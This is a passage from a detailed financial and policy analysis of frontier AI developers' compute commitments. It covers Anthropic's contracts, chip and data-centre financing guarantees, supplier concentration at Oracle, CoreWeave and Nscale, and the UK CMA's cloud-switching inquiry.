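Subtracting the $213.8 billion from $895.4 billion leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%, with no such condition. If the total counts the SpaceX agreements in full, Anthropic could also avoid roughly $100 billion by giving notice in early 2027, which would lower the share to about 65%. Ending the conditional contracts would save Anthropic little at first, because they account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion it expected to pay in the year after September 2026.

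### Subletting and transfer

It is unknown whether Anthropic may sublet its capacity or transfer a contract to another company. Reporting on the filings covers the grounds for ending contracts in detail, but no known term permits or forbids subletting.

The contracts that Anthropic attached to its registration statement do not settle what it would owe if it stopped using its capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits in the October filing, which include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud services contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did attach, including the price of each block of chips. US rules let companies black out terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors.

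AIStockWire notes that tenants often resell leased data centre space. Anthropic could in principle do the same at a site where it leases the chips and a partner runs the building. It has less freedom in practice under a cloud contract, because Google or Amazon operates the machines and could refuse to admit a new user. Even if subletting were completely banned, Anthropic could still run its own models for paying customers on those chips, as it already does.

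### Customers who can leave

Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes for the year after September 2026.

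Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering lower prices to customers that sign for several years with a minimum spend, which in effect passes on a small part of its own take-or-pay terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it decides how much compute to buy by assuming slow growth, at around the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If its forecasts are sound, revenue should exceed that level nine times out of ten.

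This caution may not help much after a withdrawal. The forecasts presumably assume that Anthropic keeps releasing better models. If it stopped, revenue could fall below even the cautious forecast.

### The price of short-term compute

Buying too little capacity in advance also costs money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, just over half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. Much of the short-term compute may have come from SpaceX, which earned about the same amount from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

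Anthropic reported that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity, but didn't give the difference. If the premium was 25%, the same compute under multi-year contracts would have cost $4.0 billion, so Anthropic paid $1.0 billion extra. At a premium of 50%, it paid about $1.7 billion extra.

The expensive short-term compute was only part of the reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss. Rijo reports that Anthropic also blamed $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

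As long as short-term compute costs more than multi-year compute, a developer with an old contract could sublet capacity it no longer needs for more than it pays, if the contract allows this. Anthropic would then have no reason to want to end the contract. If short-term prices fell below the contract price, Anthropic would lose money on every chip it sublet.

### How much capacity a withdrawal would free

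Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research.

The $9.7 billion cannot all be compute, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was all compute, about $6.5 billion of that expense, or 73%, remained for research and any other use, such as free users. The share for research alone would be lower if free users took much of the $6.5 billion, and higher if the cost of serving customers included things other than compute.

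Anthropic could use much of this capacity to serve customers. According to its filing, it manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Its software assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. But to fill all the capacity it used in the first half with customers' work, it would have had to do about 3.7 times as much of that work as it did, at the same cost per unit.

Some of that demand exists. In a November survey by the research company Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude models said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey didn't measure how much more these companies would have bought. Many would probably buy more at first, but it is doubtful that they would buy nearly four times as much of a model that was no longer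 improving. The obligations also grow every year until about 2030.

Anthropic would then have to resell the rest or ask its suppliers to take it back. If it returned capacity to Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also develop AI models, the supplier would decide whether to use the chips itself or rent them to thousands of cloud customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. If Anthropic had the right to sublet, it could choose the new users itself. If it had stopped training to slow the field, it could then turn down a rival, but it would have to accept a lower price if that rival was the highest bidder.

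### If the money ran out

Zinner points out that a supplier's right to payment is worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, together enough for just over two years of payments at the rate due in the first year. The share sale then raised about $81.3 billion.

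Suppose Anthropic kept everything the sale raised, and after September 2026 had no revenue and no costs except compute. It would start with about $213 billion. The first year's payments would leave about $142 billion, which would cover later payments of $117 billion a year until late 2028. Continued sales to customers would extend that date, and salaries and other costs would bring it forward. A withdrawal would therefore probably not make the company insolvent at once, even if its customers left quickly.

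Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic postpone some of its rent on leased chips by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of paying cash. Interest is added to the debt each quarter at 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one.

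Other financing might be unavailable when Anthropic needed it. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets, and Amazon has offered up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity. If Anthropic had stopped expanding, it could miss both sets of targets.

A developer that stopped using its capacity would still owe most of the money only if it remained solvent. Under US bankruptcy law, an insolvent company can usually reject a contract it no longer wants. The supplier then becomes one of many creditors and may recover only part of its loss. For leases of buildings, the law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to three years' worth at most, so the claim under a site contract that runs to 2045 could shrink considerably if a court treated the contract as such a lease.

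The same law can make contracts easier to transfer. An insolvent company can usually keep a valuable contract and assign it to a buyer, even if the contract forbids this, as long as the buyer can show it will make the payments. For a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, that requirement favours hyperscalers and rival developers over small companies. Contracts that no buyer wanted would end, and the suppliers would decide who used the capacity next.

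### If the suppliers agreed to new terms

Anthropic and its suppliers change their contracts often. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, and Anthropic signed or amended about $245 billion of commitments after June. So far the minimum payments have grown, while Anthropic wanted more compute and its suppliers wanted to sell it, so these changes are only weak evidence that the suppliers would agree to a reduction.

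The largest suppliers could afford to release Anthropic from its commitments. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each of these commitments with the supplier's revenue. It was 4.1% of revenue for Google's parent company Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. For Broadcom and the cloud company Akamai it was about 39%, and for Nscale it was about 23 times revenue. Nscale could hardly release Anthropic without endangering itself, especially if it had borrowed against the contract.

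Amazon has another reason to be flexible. At the end of September it valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum of $110 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend with it over ten years. Forcing Anthropic into insolvency to collect that money would make little sense if it destroyed the holding. But a withdrawal would itself reduce the value of the shares, perhaps greatly, and Amazon might then care more about being paid for the compute.

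Market prices would probably influence a supplier's decision to release Anthropic from a contract more than goodwill would. If Anthropic withdrew alone while chips were scarce, the supplier could quickly rent the capacity to another customer, perhaps for more than Anthropic was paying, and would lose little by agreeing. If demand fell across the industry, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to want to leave, the supplier would struggle to find another customer and would insist on the minimum payments.

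## Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers that depend on two customers

OpenAI probably accounts for about two-fifths of the backlog of contracted revenue at both Oracle and Microsoft, and Anthropic for a similar share at Nscale, a far smaller company. Lenders have relied on such contracts when financing chips and buildings, and stronger companies have guaranteed some of the debt. If either developer stopped paying, the losses would reach well beyond its direct suppliers. A guarantor might also get to decide who used the compute next, and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, is the guarantor at several of Anthropic's sites.

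### How much of each backlog comes from the two developers

Suppliers rarely publish each customer's share of their backlog, because US rules don't require them to. As Cape Fear Advisors explain, a company must report any customer that brings in at least 10% of a year's revenue, but it reports its backlog only as a total. A customer whose contract has barely started can therefore make up much of a backlog without appearing in the supplier's accounts.

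Microsoft disclosed its share for December 2025. The other percentages in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing the value of known contracts by the total backlog. For Amazon and Google, the table gives contract values but no share.

| Supplier | Total backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion (August 2026) | About 45% | – | Estimate from a reported contract |
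| Microsoft | $625 billion (December 2025) | About 45% | – | Disclosed |
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | About 42% | About 7% | Estimate from the December share and Anthropic's filing |
| Amazon | – | Up to $138 billion | At least $110 billion | AIStockWire's tally and Anthropic's filing |
| Google | – | – | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion (September 2026) | About 17% | – | Estimate from contracts that CoreWeave disclosed |
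| Nscale | $103.4 billion (August 2026) | – | About 43% | Estimate from Nscale's filing |

Much of Oracle's backlog comes from one contract with OpenAI. In September 2025, Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year. GuruFocus' *Oracle Secures $300B OpenAI Deal, Boosting Cloud Backlog* attributed $317 billion of this to OpenAI, but the contract was for $300 billion over five years, so some of the increase probably came from other customers. The contract made up 66% of Oracle's backlog then and about 45% in August 2026, assuming that OpenAI had signed nothing more and Oracle had delivered little of the contracted capacity. OpenAI would have to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, compared with Oracle's total revenue of $67.4 billion in its 2026 financial year.

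Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, or roughly $281 billion. By September the backlog had grown to $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Scott (2026), in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*. If OpenAI still owed the same amount, its share would be 42%, but it may owe less because it has been paying. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is much larger, around 70% according to an analysis reported by Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable, but it would have a lot of AI capacity to fill.

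The size of Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google depends on what counts as a commitment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, cites a tally by The Information in which they total more than $300 billion over roughly ten years. The minimum payments in Anthropic's filing add up to $231.3 billion. The difference is probably capacity that Anthropic may take but has not promised to pay for.

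CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than its reputation suggests. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, published on Business Wire, it put OpenAI's total commitments at up to $22.4 billion. That was 40% of its backlog at the time, but CoreWeave said no customer exceeded about 35%, so dividing contract values by backlog somewhat overstates the share. The backlog has more than doubled since. Meta has signed contracts worth more in total than OpenAI's, for up to $14.2 billion in 2025 and up to $21 billion in March 2026. CoreWeave's current revenue is still highly concentrated, though, with two customers providing 65% of it in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

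Smaller suppliers are the most exposed. At their maximum value, Nscale's contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft make up about 85% of the total value of its contracts, and its revenue in 2025 was just $33 million. SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building data centres for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. It reports a backlog of about $439 billion, which it describes in its filing as "a hypothetical estimate", but expects to earn only about $1 billion of that within two years.

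### The loan behind Anthropic's leased Google chips

A supplier can borrow against a developer's promise to pay rent, as CoreWeave does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) details the longer financing chain behind Anthropic's leased Google chips.

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. It pays for them by borrowing up to $34.5 billion from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, and from Blackstone and several banks. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay the interest and repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment that secures it. They expect to have lent about $24 billion by summer 2027.

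Broadcom guarantees most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom then covers what they have not recovered, up to a reported $29 billion.

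If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get that $15 billion plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, leaving aside interest and fees. The B lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom would therefore pay the most when used chips sell for very little, which is most likely when developers in general have stopped buying them.

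The guarantee makes the debt cheaper. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as the most the guarantee could be worth to the A2 lenders, because they also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before the B lenders.

If Broadcom took over the lease, it would have to find another user for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Google already runs more TPUs than anyone else, so it would probably be the easiest customer to sign up. Smaller companies could use them too, but most would need a cloud company to run the chips.

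### Google's guarantee for the buildings

The chips also need data centres, and project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies them to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Fluidstack pays the project companies, which repay their lenders. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. Fluidstack probably couldn't pay for long without Anthropic's money, so a default by Anthropic would soon trigger Google's guarantee as well.

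At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build 378 megawatts. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in exchange for this support.

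Google's support for each building starts only when its lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish construction. Epoch AI suggests that the risk of delay and the limits on Google's support help explain the high interest rate.

Google thus has first claim on a site like Lake Mariner if the rent stops. It trains frontier models and designs the chips that the site will hold, so it could prefer taking over the lease to paying to end it. A default by Anthropic could then move the capacity directly to a rival developer, without smaller buyers getting a chance to bid. The terms differ between the sites, so this may not apply equally to all five.

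The debt on the buildings comes to about $10.6 million per megawatt, compared with up to $34.5 million for the chips. A new tenant that had to bring its own chips would therefore need to finance most of the cost again.

### Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed that until 13 April 2032 it would buy any CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take. Varghese reported for Reuters that the order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. The agreement appears to give CoreWeave some protection against losing a large customer, but the protection is small compared with its contracts.

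If $6.3 billion is the limit, it equals less than 5% of CoreWeave's backlog and about half the revenue the company expects for 2026. At $3 per chip-hour, the money would rent about 240,000 H100s for one year. Those chips would draw roughly 350 megawatts, a fifth of the power CoreWeave had running in autumn 2026. Spread from December 2026 to April 2032, the money would rent about 45,000 H100s, which would draw 4% of that power.

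Nvidia's obligation also depends on why the capacity is unused. CoreWeave's filing, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave's unused cloud capacity*, refers to capacity "not fully utilized by its own customers" and "residual unsold capacity". If OpenAI kept paying for chips it left idle, CoreWeave would already have sold that capacity, so Nvidia would probably owe nothing. Nvidia would probably have to pay if OpenAI defaulted and CoreWeave took the chips back. Nvidia would owe nothing for a data centre that CoreWeave had not finished, because the agreement requires CoreWeave to deliver a working service.

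Converge Digest's *NVIDIA to Buy CoreWeave's Unused Capacity* reports that either company can end the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if the other enters insolvency proceedings and doesn't resolve them within 90 days. Nvidia might therefore be able to withdraw when CoreWeave most needed the money, although US bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce such insolvency clauses.

The agreement could still help smaller users. CoreWeave subtracts from its backlog an estimate for committed capacity that it has the right to resell. This deduction probably refers to the Nvidia order. If so, CoreWeave can rent the capacity to other customers, and Nvidia pays only for the rest. CoreWeave would then have time to sign up many small customers instead of renting a whole cluster to the first large buyer.

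### 8 October 2026

On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had been circulating for several weeks. That figure was higher because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to compare it with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's doesn't.

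Shares in several suppliers fell that day. Cape Fear Advisors cite a count by CNBC during trading hours:

| Company | Fall in share price |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8% |
| Oracle, Intel, Super Micro | 6% each |
| AMD, Broadcom | 5% each |
| Nvidia | 3% |

The timing suggests that investors treat OpenAI's revenue as a sign of whether its suppliers will get paid. They have reason to, since $50 billion a year would not cover the average payment under the Oracle contract alone. But the falls are weak evidence of how dependent each supplier is. Intel and Super Micro make chips and servers and don't rent out compute on anything like Oracle's scale, yet their shares fell as much as Oracle's. That looks more like investors selling AI shares in general. The figures also come from the middle of the trading day, and without a comparison with the wider market they don't isolate the report's effect on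 prices.

The contracts had not changed, and no one had reported that OpenAI had missed a payment or lost sales. Cape Fear Advisors searched everything the seven companies filed on 8 and 9 October and found no mention of OpenAI.

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Even with an 8% fall on the day of the report, they would have had to fall another 35% on other days. Such falls can seriously harm a company that sells shares to pay for construction. CoreWeave raised about $3 billion that way in the first four months of 2026, and at a price 40% lower it would have had to issue two-thirds more shares to raise the same amount.

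### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because suppliers invest in their customers, lend to them or guarantee their debts, and the customers spend the money on the suppliers' products. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to CoreWeave, owns shares in it and has promised to rent any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. These sales may be a poor measure of demand from buyers outside such arrangements.

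Cape Fear Advisors is neutral on such deals. It points out that they are common in industries where companies must spend heavily before earning anything, and it prefers to judge each company separately.

Epoch AI's account of the Anthropic deals supports a more favourable reading, in which large customers make it possible to build capacity that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic announced its plan to invest $50 billion in data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It could not have paid for the chips and buildings itself, but its promise to pay rent helped raise nearly $50 billion of debt. Most of the cash came from outside investors, and Broadcom and Google supplied guarantees, so the financing was not simply circular. Investors also lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be what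 limits frontier compute in the near future.

CoreWeave's customers finance construction more directly, through the prepayments that Global Data Center Hub describes. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave spent $7.5 billion more on operations and construction than these brought in, and it received more cash from customers' prepayments than from its operations.

This argument is stronger for buildings than for chips. A loan can pay for a power connection or a data centre that nobody had planned, but it cannot quickly increase the number of chips that TSMC makes. When factories are full, some of the chips a well-financed developer buys would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Over several years, the developer's orders may lead manufacturers to add capacity.

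The opposing view is that this financing ties many companies to the success of one or two. In *Concentration Risk*, Zitron (2026) defines the term as relying so heavily on a few customers or investments that losing them would cause massive harm, and predicts a financial crisis in Silicon Valley. A developer's failure would hurt its suppliers and guarantors at the same time. Broadcom, for example, sells chips for Anthropic's use, guarantees debt that Anthropic's rent repays, and has agreed to accept Anthropic's notes in place of some of that rent. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose sales, have to honour its guarantee and hold notes of doubtful value.

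The exposure could also grow, because Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028, for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. If Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion per gigawatt, its guarantees on 20 gigawatts would total $580 billion, although it would owe less at any one time as Anthropic and others repaid earlier debt. Each guarantee may then be worth much less than if Broadcom had backed only one deal.

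Smaller cloud companies are less able to absorb setbacks. CoreWeave's interest bill in the third quarter was $846 million, 23% of its revenue. An analyst quoted by Dina called the company "a structurally challenged business", even though its sales had risen 168% in a year. CoreWeave warns investors that losing a top customer would harm its finances, and that its long-term contracts could leave it with excess capacity if the economy changed.

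Each view is right about some of the companies. The guaranteed deals bring in outside money, and Google could absorb the loss of Fluidstack's rent. Nscale and the lenders who hold unguaranteed debt have no comparable financial strength. Larger companies would be in real danger mainly if demand fell across the industry.

### What would happen to the projects if a customer left

On the favourable view, data centres that are already running would change users and little compute would be lost. The chips would still work, the lenders would want income, and a guarantor would have good reason to find a new tenant quickly. Critics can accept that the machines would survive and still expect their owners to fail. A cloud company that lost its main customer would still owe interest, and its creditors might have to sell its data centres cheaply. Capacity could stand idle while they negotiated, and most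 buyers with enough cash would be hyperscalers or large developers.

Planned projects are more vulnerable on either view. If lenders will pay for a data centre only because a customer has promised to use it, construction may never start without that promise, unless another customer signs, as has happened at some sites. A withdrawal would then reduce the world's future compute as well as change who uses it. The reduction would be smaller where the developer had outbid others for scarce chips or power, because those bidders could build instead.

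Critics would expect the damage to spread further, with lenders raising their rates or refusing to finance projects for customers that were still paying. Events in autumn 2026 offer only a limited test of this, because no major customer had defaulted. After its shares fell in October, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, but it still planned its much cheaper loan against customer contracts. Lenders evidently still trusted good contracts even though they doubted the company that held them. A customer default would give them reason to doubt the contracts too.

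Much of the backlog is for capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver. CoreWeave expected to earn only 36% of its $98.8 billion backlog within two years of March 2026, and a quarter of it after more than four years. Only $2.6 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion in contracts was active at the end of August. If Anthropic left Nscale, there would be few working chips for anyone to take over, and Nscale might never build the remaining capacity.

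## The British inquiry into cloud services: why customers rarely switch

If a developer withdrew, other customers could take over its chips only if they could move their work to the cloud that houses those chips. The most detailed official evidence on how readily cloud customers switch providers comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, which found that fewer than 1% do so in a year. Most of the obstacles to switching it identified would matter little to a frontier developer, which can move its work but must keep making its minimum payments. They would matter more to the ordinary businesses that might take its place, unless the freed chips are in a cloud those businesses already use.

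### How the CMA investigated

The communications regulator Ofcom studied cloud services, then referred them to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* raised concerns about technical barriers to switching and about discounts that reward customers for staying with one provider. The CMA published provisional findings in January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July 2025, according to the timetable in its *Cloud services market investigation*.

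The CMA used its legal powers to collect customer records from Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It also held hearings, read internal documents and used customer interviews by the research company Jigsaw. It was wary of the customer surveys that the companies submitted. The CMA's *Appendix C* explains that ideas such as switching and using several clouds don't suit simple survey questions. For example, a company with its own servers and one public cloud might say that it uses two clouds.

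The CMA measured the use of several clouds by matching customer names across the three companies' records for 2020 to 2023. It ignored a customer's spending with a provider if the total was below $1,000 a year, since the customer might only have been trying the service. The matching could miss a customer listed under two different names, and it counted a company as using several clouds even if its subsidiaries had chosen them separately. The CMA therefore treats the results as rough magnitudes.

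The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* puts ordinary computing and "accelerated" computing, which uses AI chips, in separate markets, and the final decision confirms that customers can't substitute one for the other. AI chips that a developer gave up would therefore be of little use to a business that needs more ordinary servers.

### Two large providers and few switches

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). AWS and Microsoft each supplied 30% to 40% of basic infrastructure such as processing and storage, and Google supplied 5% to 10%. The CMA publishes many of its figures only as ranges to protect confidential data. It concluded that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power, partly because both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

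AWS replied that its share had fallen substantially since it started the business in 2006 and that cloud services account for less than 15% of IT spending. The CMA accepted that AWS's share had fallen, but expected the two companies to keep their lead because new competitors face very high costs.

Customers use a second cloud more often than they switch. The CMA's *Appendix I* gives these figures for 2023:

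| Customer's yearly cloud spending | Share using at least two of the three clouds | Share of those customers' spending that goes to their main cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | About 2% | 66% |
| Over $20 million | 50% to 60% | 85% |
| All customers | 7.5% | About 80% |

Customers with more than one cloud accounted for 41% of all spending. If they spent 15% to 20% of that outside their main cloud, second and third clouds received only 6% to 8% of the total.

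AWS and Microsoft cited surveys in which customers commonly use several clouds. A provider that the CMA doesn't name said that most of the tenders it had entered came from its existing customers, which suggested that they didn't feel locked in. The CMA gave this less weight than its own figures. Most customers buy cloud services without a tender, and those that hold one are already willing to consider a rival.

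### Technical differences

Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so an application built for one often needs changes to run on another. The customer's engineers may have to rewrite code, rebuild security settings and learn new tools. The CMA also found that delays in sending data between clouds and poor information from providers discourage customers from moving.

Switching cloud providers can take from weeks to years. The CMA's *Appendix N* reports that a start-up may need only a few weeks. A large supermarket said that even its simplest applications would take more than a month to move and the most complex more than a year. A financial institution expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees.

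AWS argued that most customers can move within 60 days and cited two companies that had migrated to its cloud. The CMA was not persuaded, because one company had moved from its own servers and the other had moved live video streams, which is an unusual case. The CMA's own evidence on timing is also limited, since only nine customers commented, but they agreed that large organisations need far more than two months.

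AI may already be making switching easier. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work "at least to a degree". Most of its evidence on switching predates the agents available in late 2026.

### Charges for moving data out

Cloud providers charge customers for sending data to another cloud. To estimate how much these "egress fees" would add to the cost of switching, the CMA multiplied the amount of data each customer stored by the provider's list price and compared the result with the customer's yearly cloud bill. It also spread the cost over three years, the typical length of a contract.

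In the CMA's illustration of tiered prices, the first 50 terabytes cost $0.05 per gigabyte and the next 50 cost $0.04. Moving 100 terabytes would then cost $4,500. For a customer that spends $60,000 a year on cloud services, that would be 7.5% of one year's bill, or 2.5% of three years' bills.

Most real customers would pay less to move their data. According to the CMA's *Appendix M*, at least 70% of each provider's customers could have moved all their data in 2022 for no more than 5% of that year's bill. If the cost were spread over three years, at least 90% would have paid no more than 5% a year. The smallest customers of AWS and Microsoft faced the highest charges relative to their spending.

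AWS and Microsoft objected that the calculation ignores negotiated discounts. The CMA replied that the calculation also leaves out some costs, such as the cost of sending data between the two clouds while both are running. The CMA couldn't tell whether these omissions cancelled out.

The companies also pointed out that few customers had used their free transfer offers. All three introduced the offers in early 2024, before the European Union required them to. The CMA considered the low uptake inconclusive because the offers came with many conditions. Customers had to apply in advance and normally finish the transfer within 60 days, and Microsoft's customers had to leave its cloud entirely. Some customers may not have known about the offers. The CMA added that the ability to leave can put pressure on a provider even if few customers leave.

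The CMA called egress fees a key commercial barrier, although its own figures suggest they explain only a small part of the low switching rate. The CMA's *Appendix O* reports that few customers who had switched or considered switching mentioned the fees without being asked. A charge of a few per cent of a yearly bill is also small compared with a year's work for 1,000 people. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing the fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should look at how the largest providers bundle their products.

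### Microsoft's software licences

Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server. They can run these on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, or on a rival's, but the terms are often worse on a rival's. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for the software than it charges its own cloud customers. Customers also usually can't use licences they already own on AWS or Google.

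Microsoft replied that Amazon and Google could still compete profitably for this work. The CMA disagreed, finding that the two companies' estimated margins were consistent with Microsoft partly shutting them out. Customers also used some of the products far more on Azure than on the other clouds, which the CMA attributed at least partly to the licence terms.

### Spending commitments

Under a committed spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider over several years in return for a discount, as the CMA's *Committed spend agreements working paper* explains. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are similar but far larger.

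These discounts can make it harder for a rival to win part of a customer's work. Suppose a customer plans to buy services with a list price of £10 million from its main provider and pays £9 million after a 10% discount. A rival wants to take over £2 million of this work. If the customer commits only the remaining £8 million to its main provider, its discount falls to 8% and it pays £7.36 million. The rival can then charge at most £1.64 million for its share without making the customer worse off, so it must offer at least 18% off the list price to match the main provider's 10% discount. Whether it can afford this depends on its costs.

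AWS (2024) argued that the discounts could harm competition only if they shut out rivals as efficient as AWS, and that the CMA would have to weigh any such effect against the savings for customers. The CMA based its own test on AWS's economic analysis but changed some of the assumptions (*Appendix U*). It concluded that rivals could compete profitably and that the agreements, in their current form, did not harm competition. It reached a similar conclusion about cloud credits, the free usage that large providers give to new customers.

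The CMA's *Appendix V* reports that the agreements still led some customers to use services they did not need, or to move more work to a provider than they otherwise would have, to reach their spending targets. Some committed to more than they ended up spending. The longest contracts lasted between six and eight years at AWS and between eight and ten at Microsoft.

The finding of no harm is a poor guide to what happens if a customer's needs shrink. In the example above, once the customer has committed to the full £10 million, it owes the £9 million even if it moves the work, so no rival could win the £2 million of work on price until the contract ended. Microsoft told the CMA that customers have substantial demand beyond their commitments, for which other providers can compete. That may be true of a growing business, but a developer that had stopped training might need less than it had committed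 to.

### What followed in Britain

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board investigate AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the board chose to rely on voluntary steps instead. AWS and Microsoft agreed to give British customers 180 days to move their data for free and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds used side by side. They also agreed to build direct connections between their data centres and Google's.

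Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that the commitments do not bind the companies. But both companies agreed to write the transfer terms into customers' contracts, which gives customers a legal claim even though the CMA can't enforce the terms as rules.

When the board reviewed progress in October, it found that the companies had reduced their fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The finding applied both to switching and to using several clouds (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November the CMA asked software developers about the remaining technical barriers, including the systems that control who can use a cloud account (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

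The CMA was stricter about software because it had seen no real progress on Microsoft's licences. It opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. On 16 October, its *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give Microsoft strategic market status in this area, which would allow the CMA to regulate the licence terms.

### European rules

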